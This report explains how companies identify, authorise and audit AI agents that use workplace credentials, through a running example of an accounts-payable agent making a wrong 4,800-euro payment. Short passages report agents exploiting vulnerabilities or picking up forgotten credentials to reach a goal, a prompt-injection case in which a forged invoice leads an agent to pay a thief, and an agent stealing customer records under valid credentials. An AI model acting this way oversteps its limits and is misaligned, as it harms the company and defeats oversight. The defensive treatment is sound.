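# Verifying the Identity and Accountability of AI Agents That Hold Workplace Credentials

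## AI agents, credentials and the question of who acted

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools, over several steps. Organisations now let agents read mail, change code and prepare payments. To do this, an agent needs access to the organisation's systems, and it often uses an employee's own login. The systems then record the employee's name whether the employee or the agent did the work. Verifying an agent's identity means establishing which program acted, on whose behalf and with what permission. Accountability means that a person or an organisation answers for the result.

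Agents are already common in some industries, though few firms let them act alone. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage. About 100 firms responded, and the figures are self-reported. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey across industries by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

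Neither survey describes the typical company. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper with nationally representative data, found that only 18% of firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, sometimes without their employer having formally adopted it.

### What an agent does with a task

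Dana works in accounts payable, the office that pays a company's suppliers. Dana uses an agent that prepares payments of up to 5,000 euros and delegates supplier checks to a second agent. One morning, Dana types an instruction to pay the invoices due this week.

An AI agent works in a loop. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps: the agent takes in instructions, fetches further context from other resources, processes the results, may take some action, and returns a response. The NIST project does not cover language models that answer only from their training data.

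In Dana's case the program first sends the instruction to the language model, along with a list of available tools: search the mailbox, read a supplier's record, create a payment. The model returns text that names a tool and the values to put into it, and the program makes the call, since the model cannot open a mailbox itself. The program then adds the invoices to the model's input, and the model picks the next step, which might be to look up the supplier's record, or to search the mail again because an invoice number does not match. Once the first agent has a supplier and an amount, it sends the supplier's details to the second agent, which runs its own loop, perhaps comparing the bank details with those on earlier invoices. If the second agent's answer is favourable, the first agent creates the payment in the finance system and reports back to Dana.

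Nobody wrote this sequence down beforehand, yet almost every step requires access to a restricted system, such as the mail server or the supplier database. Each time, the program has to present a credential that the system will accept.

### Credentials and what they prove

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, key, certificate or token. Systems use credentials for two jobs that are easy to confuse: authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation, which decides whether that party may do what it asks. When Dana signs in, the finance system authenticates Dana. When Dana then tries to change a supplier's bank details, the system checks whether Dana's role allows it, and it can refuse even though it has already established who is asking.

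Systems issue access tokens so that users don't have to sign in again for every request. An access token is a digital pass, usually short-lived, that states what its holder may do at a given service. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. An API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends to a service with each request, has the same weakness. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, points out that neither proves identity, because any person or program that gets hold of one can present it. People also tend to leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A valid bearer token therefore shows that someone once obtained a permission, but not who is using it now.

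### Giving a program access without giving it a password

The crudest way to let a program act for an employee is to give it the employee's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs, for a period the employee can't limit. The employee can't revoke one program's access without changing the password, which locks out every other program that uses it. A break-in at any of these programs exposes the password and everything it protects. Hardt was writing about ordinary web applications, such as a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The practice has returned with AI agents, and NIST describes people giving them personal and company credentials as a common pattern.

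OAuth 2.0, the standard that Hardt edited, gives the program a credential of its own instead. It involves four parties. The user (in the standard's language, the resource owner) can grant access. The application, or client, wants access. The service, or resource server, holds the data, and the authorisation server issues the tokens. With Dana as the user, the agent's program as the application and the finance system as the service, the exchange runs like this:

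1. The program asks for authorisation, preferably by sending Dana to the authorisation server.
2. Dana signs in there and agrees, and the program receives a grant, which is a credential representing Dana's consent.
3. The program presents the grant to the authorisation server and authenticates itself.
4. The authorisation server checks both and issues an access token.
5. The program sends the token to the finance system along with its request.
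6. The finance system checks the token and, if it is valid, carries out the request.

Dana's password goes only to the authorisation server. The token can carry far fewer permissions than Dana has, and it can expire within minutes. Agents use more or less the same arrangement. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools and data, uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation.

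In a company, the authorisation server is usually part of the identity provider, the central system where employees sign in and which confirms their identity to the company's other systems. Many identity providers do this through OpenID Connect, an authentication protocol built on OAuth. The workplace also complicates the role of the user. Hardt defines the resource owner as whoever can grant access. That is clearly the user when the resource is their own holiday photos, but the supplier records belong to Dana's employer. Dana may be the one who clicks "agree", but the right to give that permission belonged to the company, which may not know that anyone gave it if it has not configured its identity provider to restrict such clicks.

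Some programs act for no particular person. A nightly job that copies bank statements into the ledger typically runs under a service account, which belongs to a piece of software. OAuth's equivalent is called client credentials, in which the program authenticates as itself and receives a token without any user taking part. It suits a program acting on its own behalf, or one whose access somebody arranged with the authorisation server in advance. Identities of this general kind are common. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in enterprises that found 144 for every human one.

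### Why agents strain both arrangements

So companies already have a way to let in people and a way to let in programs, and an agent fits neither very well.

The arrangements for people depend on someone being present. Otsuka and colleagues observe that OAuth relies on a person consenting at the time and on a single step of delegation, from one application to one service. Dana's agent may prepare a payment hours after Dana last agreed to anything, and it brings in a second agent that Dana has never dealt with.

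A fixed program can run unattended because an administrator can find out what it does and permit exactly that. An administrator can't do this for an agent, because the model chooses its steps while the task is running and may choose differently the next time, even if the input is the same. Booth and colleagues therefore ask industry, as an open question, how to establish "least privilege", the narrowest permission that still lets the work get done, when nobody can fully predict the actions the work will require. An agent with too little permission stalls when it meets an unusual invoice, while one with too much can reach data and tools that nobody meant it to use. NIST warns that agents do try several paths to a goal, which can include exploiting a vulnerability or picking up a forgotten credential.

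Asking Dana to approve every step would involve a person again, but NIST expects this safeguard to weaken quickly. People who see too many prompts start clicking "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving, and an approval is then poor evidence that anyone considered the request.

NIST holds that most of these problems are decades old in identity management and that existing standards are the right foundation. Otsuka and colleagues think that infrastructure for agents can't be derived by extending what was built for humans and has to be designed from first principles. NIST has the better case on the question of who acted, because a company can already use existing standards to give Dana's agent its own identity and a narrow, short-lived token.

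Otsuka and colleagues make a stronger case about what happens once the first agent hands work to the second. In April 2026 they found no production-ready standard by which every service in such a chain could trace the authority back to a person. They are also right that better tokens will not remove the limits of authentication, which establishes who is making a request but not what that party will do next. In an attack known as prompt injection, a forged invoice can contain text that the model treats as an instruction, and an agent with valid credentials may then prepare a payment to a thief.

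### Impersonation and delegation

Impersonation means that an agent acts under a person's identity, so systems attribute its actions to that person. It need not involve deceit. It happens when Dana gives the agent a password, when the agent reuses a token issued to Dana, or when the agent runs on Dana's laptop under Dana's account, a set-up that NIST describes as common and convenient. If Dana's own login allows payments of up to 50,000 euros, the agent's 5,000-euro limit exists only as an instruction to the language model. The finance system cannot enforce that limit because it cannot distinguish the agent from Dana.

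Under delegation, the agent acts for a person but has its own identity. The token identifies both Dana, for whom the request is made, and the agent making it. The finance system can then limit the agent to 5,000 euros without changing Dana's limit, and the company can cut off the agent without locking Dana out. This takes more work, because someone has to register the agent and each service has to read and record the agent's identity. If the finance system accepts the token but logs only Dana's name, the log looks the same as it would under impersonation.

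### One wrong payment

On a Thursday, the company pays 4,800 euros into a bank account that does not belong to the supplier. The agents have been working through Dana's login. The finance system's record of who prepared the payment shows only Dana's username and the time, 12:40.

Several events could have produced that record. Dana may have entered the payment with the wrong account number. The first agent may have misread an invoice, or the second may have approved a supplier whose bank details a fraudster had altered. Someone outside the company may have found one of Dana's tokens in a log file and used it. The log line would also be the same if Dana had set up the agents without telling the employer.

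An investigator has to find out which software acted, if any did. The log can show this only if the two agents have identities separate from Dana's and from each other's. The investigator also needs to know for whom the software acted. Dana's instruction that morning covered the invoices falling due, but it is not at all clear that it covered an invoice with new bank details. Finally, the investigator needs to know whether the payment was permitted. The finance system allowed it, but the system was applying Dana's limits, and no record shows whether anyone had decided that an agent could pay into an account the company had never used before.

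Even good answers to these questions are of little use if nobody can prove them. Dana tells the investigator that the agent did it. That may well be true, but with a shared login the investigator has nothing to check it against. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny an action afterwards. NIST counts financial transactions among the uses that most require it. Without it, Dana could deny a payment that Dana really made. Honest employees also suffer, because if the agent made the 12:40 payment, Dana has no way to prove it.

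## Deciding whose identity the agent uses

The company has to decide whose identity Dana's agent uses before the record of the 12:40 payment can be of much use. The agent can use Dana's own login, a service account that several programs share, an agent identity that acts for Dana, or an agent identity with its own permissions. The choice affects what the finance system logs for the same payment and what happens on the day Dana resigns.

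| Identity used | Log entry for the payment | What the agent can reach | When Dana leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's own login | Dana | Everything Dana can reach | The agent stops when IT closes the account |
| Shared service account | The service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | Nothing changes |
| Agent identity acting for Dana | Dana and the agent | Only what both Dana and the agent may do | Dana's authority ends, but the agent's identity remains |
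| Agent identity with its own authority | The agent | Whatever the company has granted the agent | The agent carries on, and needs a new sponsor if Dana was the sponsor |

### Dana's own login

In its August 2026 post, NIST rejects credential sharing "in all contexts", whether with a colleague or a program, because sharing defeats a basic purpose of access management, which is to make someone accountable for each transaction.

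NIST makes a similar argument against running an agent on a laptop under the employee's local account, where the agent may do things the employee neither understood nor agreed to. Companies also find it hard to keep a central list of agents on laptops, and the people who run these agents tend to store permanent keys in local files.

People keep both habits because they are convenient. Dana's login already opens every system the agent needs, so nobody has to register anything or wait for an administrator. The alternatives also have limitations. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities in a company's directory, doesn't let them use the normal sign-in pages, so they can't enter web applications through single sign-on. Microsoft tells customers to connect through programming interfaces instead. If the company's finance system offers only a web page, Dana's login may be the only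 one that works. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing credentials until the secure option is also the easy one, and clerks with invoices due will probably do the same.

When an agent borrows an employee's login, other people can end up using that login too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that employees build in ChatGPT and share with colleagues. For each connected application, the builder chooses whether users sign in with their own accounts or share one connection belonging to the agent. If Dana sets up the shared connection with Dana's own finance login, a colleague can ask the agent for a payment, and the finance system will record it as Dana's. OpenAI warns builders about this risk. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that agents in the chat service Slack generally have to rely on shared connections because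 Slack can't pause a run while each user signs in.

When Dana leaves and IT closes the account, the agent stops, perhaps halfway through a payment run. Dana's colleagues may not know the agent existed. The quick fix is to reopen the account, but that puts a former employee's name on new payments.

NIST accepts that people will keep running agents on laptops, and it recommends confining them. One way is a hardened harness, a program around the model that restricts what the agent can do. Another is a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent can reach very little. Running an agent on Dana's laptop is defensible if it tidies a spreadsheet in a sandbox, using files that Dana picked, but not if it can create payments under Dana's login.

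### A shared service account

OpenAI advises builders to use a service account where possible for an agent's shared connection, and to give the account only the access the agent needs. This keeps Dana's name off a colleague's payment, but the finance system's log then shows no person. If the payments agent, the supplier-check agent and the nightly bank-statement job all use the same account, the log doesn't show which program acted either. The account also needs enough access for all three, so the supplier-check agent, which only has to read records, could create a payment.

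Dana's departure doesn't affect the account, which is partly why IT departments like this arrangement, but it is also a risk. Any key Dana copied keeps working until somebody replaces it, and nothing prompts anyone to check whether the company still needs the account.

A service account is defensible where an older system accepts nothing better and only one agent uses the account. The account then works almost like an agent identity, except that the finance system treats the agent as ordinary software. The agent platform's own records can supply some of the missing information. OpenAI logs each run of a workspace agent and each call to a connected application, so an investigator could try to match the 12:40 payment to a particular run.

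### An agent identity, with or without Dana's authority

An agent with its own identity can act for Dana or on its own authority, and its access token differs in each case. In Microsoft's system, a token for an agent acting for Dana has Dana as its "subject" and the agent as its "actor". If the agent acts on its own authority, the agent is the subject. Google Cloud also supports both arrangements, and its logs show the identities of both the agent and the user when an agent acts for a user.

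Acting for Dana is the better choice when the agent pays invoices at Dana's request. The agent keeps its own limit, which is lower than Dana's, and loses a permission whenever Dana does. If Dana leaves, a successor has to authorise the agent again, but the company keeps the agent's registration and history.

The arrangement is less convincing when Dana isn't involved. If the agent pays recurring invoices at three in the morning under consent Dana gave in March, Dana's name on the payment wrongly suggests that Dana decided to make it. The record is more accurate if the agent acts under its own authority. Microsoft recommends this set-up for scheduled tasks and monitoring, and for agents that send email from their own mailbox. It would also suit the second agent if that agent checks suppliers for the whole department.

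The danger is that such an agent may have more access than the person instructing it. An intern who isn't allowed to see suppliers' bank details could ask the supplier-check agent for them. Somebody therefore has to control who may instruct the agent as well as what it may access.

Some companies go further and give an agent a full user account. Microsoft calls such an agent a "digital worker". It has a mailbox and a presence in the company's chat system, and may have a human manager on the organisation chart. The account lets the agent use systems that accept only user accounts, but it can undo some of the benefit of a separate identity. Microsoft's audit logs record actions by an agent's user account as those of a user, while actions by an agent identity appear under "service principals", Microsoft's general category for software. Microsoft acknowledges that an investigator has to look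 up the user account's identifier to learn that an agent took the action. Agents are easier to find in the separate sign-in logs, which have a filter for them.

### Registering an agent and naming its sponsor

If an agent acts on its own authority, the log shows only the agent. To find the person responsible, an investigator needs a registry, a central list with an entry for each agent. A useful entry for Dana's agent would give its identifier, purpose and permissions, whether it is active, and who answers for it. Microsoft's administration pages show most of this for every agent identity in a company, along with its sign-in history.

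Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between an owner and a sponsor. The owner handles technical matters such as settings and credentials. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the business still needs it. According to Microsoft's description of these roles, nobody can create an agent identity without a sponsor, but an owner is optional. If Dana creates the agent and names no one, Dana normally becomes the sponsor. The head of accounts payable would be a better choice, because Dana is poorly placed to judge whether the company should keep letting an agent prepare payments.

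The rule puts a name in the entry without ensuring that anyone feels responsible. An agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's rights. Having many sponsors makes it easier to find someone who can stop an agent on a Sunday, but it assigns responsibility almost as poorly as having no sponsor. A company would do better to name one person and keep a group as backup.

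Sponsors can request access for the agent, disable it, delete it in a way that others can reverse, and hand it to another sponsor. They can't change its settings. Since September 2026, Microsoft's documentation has also stated explicitly that sponsors can't switch a disabled agent back on, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), part of a site that tracks changes to the documentation. An owner or administrator has to do that. This seems right, because a worried manager can stop the payments agent at once, but someone with technical knowledge has to look at it before it starts again.

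The registry must stay current as sponsors change jobs. When a sponsor leaves the company, Microsoft's system passes the role to the sponsor's manager. It can also notify the manager and any fellow sponsors, but only if an administrator sets up those messages. Otherwise the agents "silently transfer", according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, and the finance director could become answerable for a payments agent without having heard of it.

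Deleting an agent also leaves some of its records behind. Google Cloud keeps a deleted agent's permissions in the company's access policies as inactive entries, which somebody has to remove by hand. In Microsoft's system, an agent's user account stays in the directory after the company deletes the agent. Neither gives anyone access, since the account can't sign in and Google's leftover permissions don't pass to a replacement agent, but both clutter the lists that an auditor would use to find out which agents have access to the finance system.

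A registry can also serve mainly as a catalogue. AWS (2026) made its Agent Registry generally available on August 31, 2026, so that teams can find existing agents and tools instead of rebuilding them. According to AWS, administrators can require approval before others can see an entry. This approval controls whether colleagues can find an agent, not whether the agent can run.

Strict rules may increase the number of unregistered agents. Microsoft cautions that blocking agent identities across a whole company can push teams towards ordinary application identities, which are less transparent. The company's list of agents would then leave out the agents using those identities, and the company would know less about what they were doing.

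### How the products of Microsoft, Google and AWS differ

Microsoft builds every agent identity from a "blueprint", a template for one kind of agent. In Microsoft's example, several regional teams use a sales assistant. Each team's agent has its own identity, and an administrator can restrict or disable all of them together through the blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for the agents made from it, so the agent identities have no credentials of their own.

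Sharing a blueprint makes a company's agents easier to manage, but anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to act as every agent that depends on it. Microsoft therefore advises separate blueprints when different teams operate the agents or the agents run on separate platforms. If an outside firm runs the supplier-check agent, that agent should not share a blueprint with Dana's payments agent.

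Google Cloud gives each agent an identity and a certificate when a developer deploys it. By default no other program shares that identity, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. The certificate lasts 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically. The next section, on attestation, covers how such a certificate proves which agent is calling.

AWS treats an agent's identity as a form of workload identity, which is an identity for running software. AgentCore, its agent platform, creates one automatically when a developer deploys an agent on it, and a company can create one manually for an agent that runs elsewhere. The agent uses this identity to obtain the tokens and keys it needs for other services, according to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*.

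The products differ in what happens when a developer moves or replaces an agent. Google derives the identifier from the resource that hosts the agent. If a developer deletes Dana's agent and deploys an identical copy under the same name, the copy has a new identifier and none of the old permissions. AWS designs its identities to stay the same across deployment environments. Google's approach prevents a replacement from inheriting access unnoticed, but it splits the history of "the payments agent" across several identifiers, which the company's registry has to link. With AWS, the history can stay under one identifier, but an investigator may need other records to tell which deployment made the 12:40 payment.

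Microsoft is also the only one of the three whose description of agent identity requires a sponsor. Google Cloud's overview and AWS's guide to workload identities don't mention one, so a company that relies on them should record a sponsor itself.

With any of these products, the agent's identity may not reach the system where the payment happens. Google lets agents use API keys for outside services that support nothing better, and even passwords, though it advises against them. If the finance system accepts only a shared key, its log will show the key's account, as it did before the company bought the product. Google's credential store records which agent used a user's credentials, but that record is in a separate log from the finance system's.

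### Software, running copy, task or sub-agent

All of this assumes that "Dana's agent" is one thing. In practice the company may install one payments program, run twenty copies of it for different clerks, start a fresh session for each batch of invoices, and let a session create its own helpers. Booth and colleagues left the matter open in their concept paper, asking industry whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or depend on the task, and whether to tie an identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

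This question predates language models. Richer (2010) proposed an addition to OAuth that would distinguish several copies of one application authorised by the same user, two years before the standard appeared. The distinction seldom mattered for ordinary applications, such as one for printing photos, because every copy does much the same thing. It matters more for agents, because copies of an agent can behave very differently depending on what each one has read.

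Microsoft gives an identity to each role. The payments agent and the supplier-check agent would each have one, because they do different jobs and need different permissions. Twenty copies of the payments agent would share one identity. Microsoft argues that separate entries for copies create administrative work with no benefit for audit or access control. It also advises against creating an identity for every meeting or document, and suggests that the application track individual sessions itself.

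A company can make an exception and give each department or user a separate agent identity if their permissions differ. Microsoft considers this practical for tens or low hundreds of agents. An agent that coordinates others can also create a temporary identity for one task and delete it afterwards. This limits how long a stolen identity is useful, but creating the identity adds an unpredictable delay.

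McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, raises the opposite problem. An agent platform typically registers with OAuth once and then runs many sessions under that registration, so the services it calls can't tell the sessions apart. McGuinness gives the example of an agent that steals customer records while using a valid token and a user's valid permission. The company can see which agent acted and for whom, but not in which session, so it doesn't know which session to shut down.

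His proposal adds an identifier for the particular session or task to the access token. The identifier stays the same for as long as that instance runs, even if its cryptographic keys change, and the platform may not reassign it to another instance while auditors might still need it. The token can also identify the agent's main model. If an agent creates a sub-agent, the sub-agent presents evidence of its own identity.

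Microsoft and McGuinness disagree about which systems should see the session identifier. Microsoft objects to filling a company's directory with thousands of short-lived entries, but McGuinness doesn't ask for that. Under Microsoft's advice, the identifier might never leave the agent's own application. McGuinness would also send it to the finance system, so the company could block the one session that read a forged invoice and let the other clerks' agents keep working. For an agent that handles money, this control is worth the extra complexity.

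The proposal is far from a standard, though. It is one person's draft, with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, and it expires in January 2027 unless somebody renews it. It also builds on McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), which a newer draft has already replaced.

For now, a company can attach permissions and a sponsor to the role, and record a separate identifier for each run. A sub-agent needs its own identity if it has different permissions or if somebody else operates it, as may be true of the supplier-check agent. A helper that the payments agent creates for two minutes to summarise a contract could probably use its parent's identity, if the record shows that the helper existed.

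### What an agent's identifier reveals about people

More precise identifiers make both a payment and Dana easier to trace. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that services will be able to link different agents' activities to one another and to the person behind them. An agent's requests can reveal more than web browsing because they may include what the person wanted and under what constraints. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs to know all of that, but linked identifiers could let someone piece it together.

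The objection is weaker inside Dana's company. An employer has a legitimate need to know who asked for a payment, and Dana benefits from a record that separates Dana's actions from the agent's. The objection is stronger when the supplier-check agent consults an outside service, such as a credit agency, which needs to know that the company authorised the request but has no obvious need to know that Dana was the clerk.

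Flanagan replies that a service can often establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The credit agency could accept proof that the request comes from an authorised agent of the company, while the company keeps the link to Dana in its own records in case of a dispute. Designers can also limit what information a system passes on. In McGuinness's proposal, the authorisation server receives detailed evidence about the environment an agent runs in, but other services don't receive it by default.

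A distinctive identifier can let outside services track Dana even if it leaves out Dana's name. McGuinness requires each instance identifier to be unique across all the applications that one issuer serves, so two outside services that compared their records could recognise the same session. They would learn little from a ten-minute session, but if the company gives Dana a personal agent whose identifier stays the same for years, they could follow Dana's work almost as well as if they had the name.

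These measures protect Dana from outsiders, but the employer still has the full record. OpenAI, for instance, gives business customers access to traces of every workspace agent run. A company that needs those traces to investigate a wrong payment could also use them to study how Dana spends the day.

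## Proving that an agent is the one it claims to be

A registry entry gives Dana's payments agent a name, but any program can send that name to the finance system. The agent needs a credential to show that the name belongs to it, and the company has to decide how the agent gets its first one. If a developer puts a password in the agent's settings file, anyone who copies the file can pose as the agent. The alternative is attestation, in which the company checks evidence of what software is running and where before it issues a credential.

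### From a started program to a verified identity

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is a set of open standards for identifying running software. The standards define the format of an identifier, the signed document that proves it, and how a program requests that document. They apply to application services in general, and an AI agent can use them like any other program. SPIRE is the project's own implementation of the standards.

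A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, which is the organisation or environment that vouches for the identity, and a path that the company chooses. KubeDojo's *Module 4.8*, part of an online course, gives examples for ordinary services. On the same pattern, Dana's payments agent could be `spiffe://company.example/finance/payments-agent` and the second agent `spiffe://company.example/finance/supplier-check-agent`. The identifier describes the software, so Dana's name belongs instead in the access token that the agent uses when it acts for Dana.

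SPIRE has a central server, which signs identities, and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows a program on a rented AWS machine from start-up to verified identity. For the payments agent, the steps would be:

1. An administrator registers the agent with the SPIRE server. The entry pairs the agent's identifier with properties that the program must have, known as selectors.
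2. The helper starts and proves which machine it is on. It submits an identity document that AWS issues to that machine, and the server checks the document with AWS.
3. The server gives the helper an identity of its own and sends it the registration entries that apply to that machine.
4. The helper obtains credentials for those entries and keeps them ready.
5. The payments agent starts and asks the helper for its identity. It presents no password.
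6. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up its properties, such as the user account it runs under and the location of the program file.
7. The helper compares these properties with the registration entries. If they match, it hands over the credential.

The credential in this example is a certificate that contains the agent's identifier and a public key. The server signs the certificate so that other systems can check that nobody has altered it. The agent also receives the matching private key, which it uses to prove that the certificate is its own. SPIFFE also offers a bearer token, but that is a poor choice for an agent that handles money.

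SPIRE replaces each certificate before it expires. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) treat renewal as another chance to check the agent and its surroundings. They also see short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation, since a company can stop renewing a certificate, but the certificate remains valid until it expires. If the payments agent had a 24-hour certificate, like those Google Cloud issues, a thief who copied its private key at nine in the morning might be able to use it until the next day.

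The reliability of this check depends on how carefully the administrator writes the registration entry. If the entry identifies the payments agent by its user account alone, every program that runs under that account on that machine matches, including the supplier-check agent if the company installed both under it. Agents that can write and run scripts add to the risk, because a script may run under the agent's account and could request the agent's identity. Adding the location of the program file narrows the match, but anyone who can replace the file can still obtain the identity.

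The evidence about the machine varies too. AWS can confirm the identity of its own machines, and a key in a security chip might identify a server in the company's basement. If nothing else can identify the machine, SPIRE accepts a join token, a one-time secret that somebody supplies when installing the helper. The company then has to trust whoever installed it.

Neither SPIFFE's overview nor Kasselman and colleagues report how often attestation wrongly accepts or rejects a program, or how much overhead it adds. A newly started agent doesn't have to wait for the server, because the helper already has the credentials. A company would have to measure the error rates and other overhead itself, perhaps starting with how many payment runs stall because an agent couldn't obtain or renew its certificate.

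### Proving possession of a key

An agent with a static API key authenticates by sending the key itself, so the finance system can't tell which of the key's holders made a payment. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, partly because they usually last a long time and are awkward to replace.

An agent can use a key pair to prove its identity to a finance system. The agent signs data with its private key, and the system checks the signature with the public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The private key never has to leave the agent's machine. The system uses a certificate to identify the key pair's owner.

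In an ordinary secure web connection, only the server presents a certificate. Under mutual TLS, the agent presents one too and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, so each side can check the other before any request goes through. This lets a certificate such as Google's prove which agent is calling. However, many companies put a proxy or load balancer in front of their systems. The agent's secure connection often ends there and the proxy opens a new one, so the finance system can verify only the proxy's identity and has to rely on what the proxy reports about the agent.

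DPoP, or Demonstrating Proof of Possession, puts the proof in the request itself, so the proof can pass through a proxy. As Flanagan explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026), DPoP ties the access token to a key that the agent controls. Each time the agent uses the token, it sends a small signed statement giving the time, the type of request and the destination address. A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign a new statement without the key. But the statement doesn't cover the body of the request, so DPoP alone wouldn't reveal that a compromised proxy had changed the account number on a payment.

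HTTP message signatures can cover the body. The agent signs chosen parts of a request, and the finance system checks that those parts arrived unchanged. The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is preparing a version for running software that requires signing several parts, including a digest of the content. Kasselman and colleagues point out that one field, the request target, usually contains only the path and query of an address. If the agent signed only that field, the signature would also be valid on a request to a different host.

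| Method | What a thief needs | Works through a proxy | Reveals a changed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The key, from anywhere that holds it | Yes | No |
| Mutual TLS | The agent's private key | Not if the connection ends there | Only between the agent and the proxy |
| DPoP | The access token and the private key | Yes | No |
| HTTP message signatures | The private key | Yes | Yes, if the signature covers the content |

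OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its outgoing web requests with HTTP message signatures, which lets websites distinguish them from an impostor's. Flanagan reports that the IETF's OAuth group discussed using these signatures to protect access tokens as well. The WIMSE group's version was still in its last round of comments in early September 2026, according to the group's IETF mailing list (2026).

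Even a correctly signed request can cause trouble if somebody sends it again. For example, a finance system that accepts the same signed payment order twice pays the supplier twice. Kasselman and colleagues recommend limiting each proof to a short period and a named recipient, and giving it a unique number so that the finance system can reject repeats.

### The AIMS draft

Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, fit these methods into a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). AIMS is neither a product nor a new protocol. The document began as an individual proposal, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth, whose last version dates from 6 July 2026. By 9 September, according to the IETF's status record for Kasselman and colleagues, the WIMSE group had adopted the work and draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced the original. The July version has these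 layers, from the bottom up:

| Layer | What it settles for the payments agent | What the draft recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Its unique name | One WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identifier |
| Credentials | What ties the name to a key | Short-lived certificates or tokens |
| Provisioning | How it gets and renews its credentials | Automatic issue after a check of the agent and its surroundings |
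| Authentication | How it proves itself to the finance system | Mutual TLS, signed proof tokens or HTTP message signatures |
| Authorisation | Whether it may create this payment, and for whom | OAuth, alongside the company's own access rules |
| Monitoring and remediation | What happens if Dana's account closes or the agent behaves oddly | Shared security alerts that lead systems to reduce or end access |
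| Policy | The company's rules for every other layer | Any format that people can review and track |
| Compliance | Whether practice matches the rules | Audits of logs and behaviour |

The order matters because a 5,000-euro limit gives no protection if any program can pose as the payments agent. Policy and compliance apply to every layer of the stack.

AIMS is based on the claim that an agent is a workload (a piece of running software) that happens to call a language model. Jeff Lombardo, one of the draft's editors, argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the necessary standards already exist but the field has an "assembly gap".

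WIMSE participants broadly supported the project but disagreed about its boundaries. At a June meeting, recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer backed the work but thought it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't make clear where WIMSE's methods end and OAuth's begin. In July, according to the IETF minutes, one participant withheld support because the draft "conflates definition". Another doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether software with only a client ID and a secret counts as one.

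AIMS fits well if Dana's company runs the payments agent on its own servers. If the agent is an outside service that Dana opens in a browser, the vendor controls the machines, and the company may see only a client ID and a secret. An agent on Dana's laptop falls between these cases. The draft's editors suggested in June that the software that companies use to manage employees' devices could supply the evidence for an agent on a laptop.

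AIMS is also permissive about evidence. The editors now use the term "posture assessment" instead of "attestation", which can cover anything from a hardware measurement to an operator's assertion. Some flexibility is sensible, since an agent that reads a public calendar needs less proof than one that pays invoices. But a company could follow AIMS and still issue certificates based only on an operator's assertion, so an auditor should ask what evidence the company checked.

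### What attestation shows about the model, prompt and tools

Attestation can provide good evidence about which code runs where. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, describes checks on the machine and on how the program was installed there. A company can also take a cryptographic hash of the program, a short value that changes if anyone edits the file, to confirm that the agent is running the version the company approved.

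An agent's behaviour also depends on its model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) objects that SPIFFE identifies the running machine or container but not the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the company runs the model on its own server, it can include a hash of the weights in the evidence. If the agent calls a model at an outside provider, the company can check only the setting that names the model. The provider could change what runs under that name, and every check on the company's own machine would still pass.

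Only part of the prompt stays fixed. The company can hash its developers' standing instructions, but it can't approve in advance what Dana will type or what the next invoice will contain. It can also confirm that the agent's configuration lists the supplier database and the payment function, but if one of those tools runs on somebody else's server, the server's owner can change what the tool does without changing the agent.

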